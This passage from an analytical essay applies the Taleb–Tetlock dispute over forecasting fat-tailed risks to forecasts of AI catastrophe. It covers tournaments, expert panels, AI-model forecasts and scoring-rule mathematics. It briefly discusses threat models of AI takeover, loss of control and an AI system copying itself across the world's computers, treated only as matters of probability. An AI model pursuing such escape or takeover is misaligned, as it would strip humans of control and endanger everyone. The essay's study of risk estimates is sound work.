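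Taleb and colleagues also make the broader claim that, because a binary bet does not hedge an open-ended loss, being good at predicting the probability "provides no information" about expected harm. They are right about hedging, since a fixed payment may cover only a small part of the loss. But a probability can help estimate expected harm even if a bet on it would not hedge the loss. Expected harm is proportional to the probability when the tail index is known. Even when the index is unknown, a tenfold rise in the probability means a tenfold rise in expected harm, provided that whatever raised the probability did not also change how severe the events would be.

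That proviso can fail. Suppose there is a 9% chance of an outbreak that kills 2 million people and a 1% chance of one that kills 100 million. A new surveillance system prevents nine tenths of the smaller outbreaks and none of the larger ones. The chance of more than a million deaths falls from 10% to 1.9%, but expected deaths fall by only 14%, from 1.18 million to 1.02 million. Anyone who judged the system by the probability alone would greatly overestimate how much it reduces expected deaths.

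### What a better probability is worth

Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent US president would have done if intelligence briefings in the autumn of 2019 had raised the estimated probability of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. Taleb and colleagues ask whether refining the estimate for a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would make a difference "in any practical situation". If severity stays the same, the first revision multiplies expected harm by ten and the second raises it by 13%. A revision changes a decision only when it moves the estimate past the probability at which action becomes worthwhile. If stockpiling protective equipment becomes worthwhile at a probability of 5%, the revision from 1% to 10% would justify it.

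Each side chose a convenient example. Tetlock's starts at 1%, well below the range of the tournaments' questions, so the tournament record does not show that forecasters could have made that revision. Taleb's falls within the tested range but is a very small change. Tetlock gives better cases in the slides. One is knowing in January 2003 that the probability that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction was 60% to 80%, rather than the certainty officials called a "slam dunk". Another is knowing in July 2015 that Greece had a 20% chance of leaving the euro rather than 40%. These gaps are large enough to affect policy and lie within the range where superforecasters have shown skill.

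Taleb and colleagues ask for proof that superforecasts have real benefits. They write that in their experience of insurance and risk management, decision makers are usually poorly equipped to use probabilities. The 2022 reply documents accuracy, but neither paper documents a decision that turned out better or worse because of a superforecast.

Tetlock and colleagues also challenged Taleb to be open about the returns of his strategies for hedging against market crashes. Taleb and colleagues replied that one track record cannot test a mathematical claim, that qualified investors can see the audited returns, and that forecasters with such skill should not need public or charitable money.

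### Whether anyone can score forecasts of extremes

If forecasters gave full distributions for extreme risks, as Tetlock and colleagues suggest, someone would still have to assess those distributions. Brehmer and Strokorb proved that there is a limit to what a score can reveal about the tail, and *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) shows that combining several scoring rules does not remove it.

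They propose checking whether outcomes exceed a high threshold as often as the forecasts implied (occurrence), and whether the excesses are as large as the forecasts implied (severity). A forecaster who doubles the probability of every death toll above a million gets severity right and occurrence wrong. Another might give the right probabilities on average but assign the high ones to the wrong occasions, so that the largest events far exceed what the forecasts for those occasions allowed. Ordinary calibration can miss such failures. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) discusses penalising them during model training.

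Brehmer and Strokorb point to a partial solution. Users of forecasts often need a high quantile, such as the loss with a 1% chance of being exceeded, or the expected shortfall, which is the average loss beyond that quantile, rather than the tail index. A score can reward an accurate expected shortfall only if the forecaster also reports the quantile. Taleb and colleagues say that insurers use expected shortfall for hedging instead of exceedance probabilities. A tournament could therefore score a quantity that Taleb considers useful, as long as the average loss is finite.

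Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026), in *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, show how to score forecasts of the tail index as well. They keep only the largest observations and divide each by the largest one they left out. If the largest outbreak left out killed 10,000 people and the three above it killed 20,000, 50,000 and 1 million, the ratios are 2, 5 and 100. Under a Pareto distribution with tail index $\alpha$, a ratio $y$ has density $\alpha y^{-(\alpha+1)}$. The average logarithmic penalty is therefore lower for a forecaster who claims an index of 0.5 (4.1) than for one who claims an index of 2 (6.2), which implies a thinner tail.

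As the data grow and the cut-off rises, the index with the best score approaches the true one. This does not contradict the earlier proof, because the method scores only the limiting shape of the tail, not the whole forecast. Bladt and Øhlenschlæger report promising simulation results even with relatively small samples, and use the method to rank five models of injury claims from car accidents. But their theory requires many independent observations from the same distribution. Insurers have thousands of claims, whereas Cirillo and Taleb's record contains 72 pandemics over many centuries, and a catastrophe without precedent provides no observations.

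## What the dispute implies for forecasts of AI catastrophe

In 2022 Tetlock helped organise a tournament on the kind of danger that the IARPA questions had left out. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked 169 people how likely various threats were to kill a large part of humanity, or all of it, by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies ways to improve forecasts, ran it from June to October. About half the participants were superforecasters and half were experts on subjects such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. (The institute's own accounts disagree on which group numbered 80 and which 89.)

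### The tournament and its aftermath

The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. In percentage points, the groups were furthest apart on AI. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, report that the AI experts' median for extinction caused by AI was 3%, and a quarter of them gave 12% or more. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three quarters of them gave 1% or less.

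Participants could earn money by persuading others, but few changed their minds. Some later blamed the format, in which they argued through written comments and could wait more than a week for an answer. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. In their 2025 journal article, Karger and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they face less risk of embarrassing feedback. The participants most worried about AI gave unusually extreme long-run forecasts but not short-run ones, and they overestimated how worried the others were. A follow-up project brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100,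 and the sceptics gave 0.12%.

The wording of a question can affect estimates even more than the choice of forecaster. When the institute asked members of the public for odds ("1 in ...") instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell by six orders of magnitude. Experts and superforecasters are more used to probabilities and may be less affected by the wording, but the tournament did not test this.

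By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and experts had given it 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a rule that predicted no change. Accuracy on these questions did not correlate with forecasters' views on long-term risk, so the results give no reason to prefer either estimate, 0.38% or 3%.

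Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the pace of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it solved one.

### Estimates from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced the panel, which then had 339 experts. In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the experts' median estimates under slow and rapid AI progress.

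Three months later, the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing forecasts from AI models on a dashboard called AIRO, which uses the median forecast of four leading models. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares these medians with the experts' overall medians.

| Chance of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
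| Experts, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The table allows a rough estimate of how much the mistakes about AI progress matter for the risk of catastrophe. If the slow and rapid scenarios were the only possibilities, raising the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 60% would raise the risk by 2050 from 1.8% to 3.4%. A forecaster could therefore be badly wrong about the speed of AI progress and still be off by only a factor of about two on the risk of catastrophe. This assumes that the estimates of risk under each scenario are right, which nobody has been able to check.

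Individual researchers often give higher figures. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Shendruk (2026) calls such a number "a hunch with a percent sign" in *Stop trusting the extinction math*.

### Where Taleb's objections apply

Taleb's objection about payoffs has little force against forecasts of literal extinction, because the severity of extinction does not vary. If an expert gives a probability of 3% and a superforecaster gives 0.38%, the expected deaths implied by their forecasts therefore also differ by a factor of about eight.

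Taleb's objection that a forecaster's score is settled too early applies fully to forecasts of AI catastrophe. A forecaster can build up a good record on questions that resolve within a few years, but extinction can never be one of those questions. The AI models on the dashboard have the same weakness. One model matched superforecasters on FRI's forecasting benchmark in July 2026, but it did so on ordinary questions with known answers.

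People who talk about "doom" don't always mean extinction. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano on the risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Such a loss could leave most people alive or kill everyone, so a single percentage for it hides how much the severity could vary, which is Taleb's complaint about binary forecasts.

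Forecasts of catastrophe tell readers more about severity when they are paired with forecasts of extinction. In the XPT, the median superforecaster gave a 9% chance of a catastrophe from any cause that kills at least 10% of humanity, and a 1% chance of extinction. The median expert gave 20% and 6%. These medians imply that about one catastrophe in nine would end in extinction according to the superforecasters, and nearly one in three according to the experts. The groups disagreed about severity as well as probability, and a question about catastrophe alone would have missed the disagreement about severity.

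The 2026 panel's question about smaller disasters is more exposed to Taleb's criticism. The median expert gives a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. At AIRO's rate of 100,000 deaths to $220 billion in damage, $100 billion is equivalent to about 45,000 deaths, so the panel's two thresholds differ in severity by a factor of about 900. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Westerman and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate both the probability and the severity of 24 risks, which partly separates the two. Their definition of a catastrophic outcome still combines more than a million deaths with more than $100 billion in losses (see their summary, *Prioritizing risks from AI*).

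The panel's two questions also leave a wide gap between them. Suppose both measured only deaths, with a 62% chance of more than 50 and a 2% chance of more than 800 million. Expected deaths could then be anywhere from 16 million to 640 million, mostly because the answers don't show how the probability falls between those two thresholds. AIRO narrows the gap with questions about several levels of harm in between. The panel's cybercrime forecasts are closer still to what Taleb asks for because they describe a distribution of losses. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects Americans to report $70 billion in losses to the FBI in 2031, with a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more.

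AI milestones have consequences that vary even more. More than 1,300 people on the forecasting website Metaculus together gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought the definition too weak for the forecast to matter much for policy. A forecaster could be right about the exams without knowing whether AI would then replace a few workers or most of them.

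The panel tries to measure consequences directly by asking how AI will compare with earlier technologies by 2040. Experts give a 35% chance that it will matter as much as electricity, 24% as much as agriculture, and 11% as much as the rise of humans, the top level of the scale. Their average rose by only 0.2 of a level between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. If each level meant ten times the impact of the one below, the 11% chance would account for about four fifths of the expected impact from these three levels. The average level would then be a poor guide to the stakes, for the reason Taleb gives about averages of fat-tailed quantities. However, the scale measures importance without separating benefit from harm.

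Taleb's preferred method, extreme value theory, can draw on records of past wars and pandemics. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that physics makes it possible to extrapolate from these to impacts larger than any on record. No AI system has ever taken control of even one country, so there are no smaller takeovers from which to estimate the probability of a global one.

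In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) suggests that the smaller AI losses we can observe might tell us something about larger ones. The AI Incident Database lists more than 1,600 incidents, from a self-driving car that struck a child to financial scams, but most are cases that were already public and that someone chose to submit. Even a perfect record would have to be extrapolated very far to reach a catastrophe. Suppose that deaths from fatal AI accidents follow a Pareto distribution that starts at one death. One accident in 800 million would kill at least 10% of humanity if the tail index were 1, and one in 28,000 would if it were 0.5. Both figures assume that an AI takeover would be a larger version of the same kind of accident. If a takeover required an AI system far more capable than those in the database, the record would have little bearing on it. Extreme value theory may therefore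 help estimate losses from AI-assisted fraud or cyberattacks, but Taleb's method has no more data on takeovers than Tetlock's does.

### Can a track record expose exaggerated fears?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should disregard estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They argue that forecasters have no comparable past events or tested theory from which to derive such a number. That leaves forecasters' judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor spend much of their essay explaining why a good track record can't justify relying on it here. They accept Tetlock's evidence on geopolitics, but argue that a person who greatly exaggerates rare dangers can still have an excellent forecasting score.

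Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that it would take about a hundred million questions with the logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score, to be 95% sure that F's score is better.

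Let $\epsilon$ be G's floor of 1%. When the true probability $p$ is below the floor, G's expected logarithmic penalty exceeds F's by

$$d(p) = p\ln\frac{p}{\epsilon} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\epsilon}$$

This difference averages about $\epsilon/4$, or 0.0025, over the questions below the floor. Only 1% of questions are below it, so the average over all questions is about 0.000025. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this difference with the luck in each forecaster's total score, which depends on which events happen to occur. The luck is large because their example gives F and G different sets of questions.

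If F and G answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out. Their forecasts are identical on 99% of the questions, so whatever happens there affects both scores equally. Let $D$ be the gap between their scores on a single question. The number of questions needed is then roughly

$$N = 1.645^2 \times \frac{\text{variance of } D}{(\text{average of } D)^2}$$

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to 95% on one side of a bell curve. For the logarithmic score, the variance and the average of $D$ are both about 0.000025, which makes $N$ about 110,000. Apart from the first row, the figures below are new calculations.

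| Questions needed for 95% confidence | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Different questions, with the constants they drop | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Same questions | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| Same questions, all with true probabilities below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

A tournament designed to detect this exaggeration would ask everyone the same questions, all about rare events, and would need about a thousand of them. That is several times as many as the XPT had, but the possibility of such a test contradicts the claim that the exaggeration is "empirically undetectable".

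Cruder exaggerations are easier to catch. Narayanan and Kapoor also compare a forecaster who gives AI extinction a 1% chance with one who gives it one in a million. If someone gave a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose true chance was one in a million, almost certainly none would happen. If the 1% forecasts were correct, the chance of none happening would be only 5%.

These corrections do not make forecasts of AI extinction credible, because the questions used to test forecasters would have to be about other rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor ask what we would make of an accurate election forecaster who predicted, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year. We would ignore the prediction, because skill at forecasting elections is no evidence of skill at forecasting alien landings. Similarly, a forecaster could show good judgment on a thousand rare floods and bankruptcies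 and still misjudge AI.

They also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high. People who find AI momentous are more likely to work on it, and many who worry about extinction share a social circle. In the XPT, 42% of experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which AI risk is a prominent concern, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Their argument from the logarithmic score is weaker. They say that an unsure forecaster should report the high end of the plausible range, because the score penalizes a near-zero forecast so heavily when the event occurs, but the best report is the average. Someone torn equally between 1% and 0.01% should say about 0.5%, which is also that person's overall probability.

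Taleb worries that forecasters can neglect the tail without losing points, while Narayanan and Kapoor worry that the same weakness in the scores lets forecasters inflate it. They also disagree about who bears the burden of proof, which the mathematics of scoring doesn't settle. Taleb puts it on those who would take a systemic risk. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on those who want to restrict AI, because restrictions limit people's freedom and harm some people more than others.

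Molly Hickman, then at Metaculus and previously at FRI, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI would probably increase the risk of extinction, and Hickman asks by how much. She also argues that changes in a forecast are informative. When Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023, its users' combined forecast rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion. However, that question resolved within weeks, and invasions have happened many times before.

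In Hickman's most useful example, a hypothetical sceptic puts the risk of AI extinction at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. If the attack happened, the sceptic would raise the extinction risk to one in a thousand. Hickman does not mention that these numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of raising the risk to one in a thousand implies a current risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's stated figure. This supports her case for numbers, because the contradiction would have stayed hidden if the sceptic had only called both events very unlikely. The sceptic must revise at least one of the numbers, but the contradiction does not show which one is wrong.

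She adds that people who are repeatedly surprised by AI progress may deserve less trust when they dismiss its dangers. That is plausible, but the XPT results published the following year do not support it, because forecasters' short-run accuracy was unrelated to their views on long-term risk.

### Taleb and Tetlock in arguments about AI

Narayanan and Kapoor discuss Tetlock and use Taleb's phrase "Black Swan" when describing Tetlock's views, but they never mention Taleb. Their case against AI forecasts therefore parallels Taleb's argument rather than applying it. Hickman's reply mentions neither Tetlock nor Taleb. Shendruk's criticism of extinction forecasts draws on Narayanan and Kapoor.

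Harford credits Tetlock with making forecasters specify an outcome and a deadline, but notes that waiting for the deadline is "not wholly satisfactory" when the outcome is everyone's death. He also tells of a computer manufacturer that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but did not ask whether people would want mainframes or laptops. Like Taleb's trader, the company could have been right about the quantity it forecast and still have made the wrong decision. But a better estimate of the tail would not have corrected its mistake, which was to overlook what kind of computers people would buy.

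Some critics of superforecasting make a different objection from Taleb's. The podcast We Are Not Saved (2021) questioned whether superforecasters had foreseen the fall of the Afghan government, and suggested that they had either made no prediction or buried a bad one. Taleb's objection would apply even if they had predicted the date correctly.

Tetlock's work now overlaps with that of his critics. He and Narayanan both helped write the report that launched the expert panel in 2025. Narayanan's participation is consistent with his essay with Kapoor, in which they reject forecasts of extinction but welcome forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects.

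Taleb's argument about ruin is the part of his work that best supports precaution on AI. He holds that repeated exposure to even a small chance of total loss eventually leads to ruin, so people should avoid such exposure however large the average gain. A 0.1% chance of extinction each year, for example, adds up to about 10% over a century. An AI system that could copy itself across the world's computers would also fit his description of a systemic risk that spreads by multiplying. But the argument requires a reason to think that the chance of ruin is more than negligible, and for AI that chance is itself in dispute.

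Taleb's public remarks on AI in 2026 include comments on AI shares and on bankruptcies, but these don't show how likely he thinks AI is to cause human extinction.
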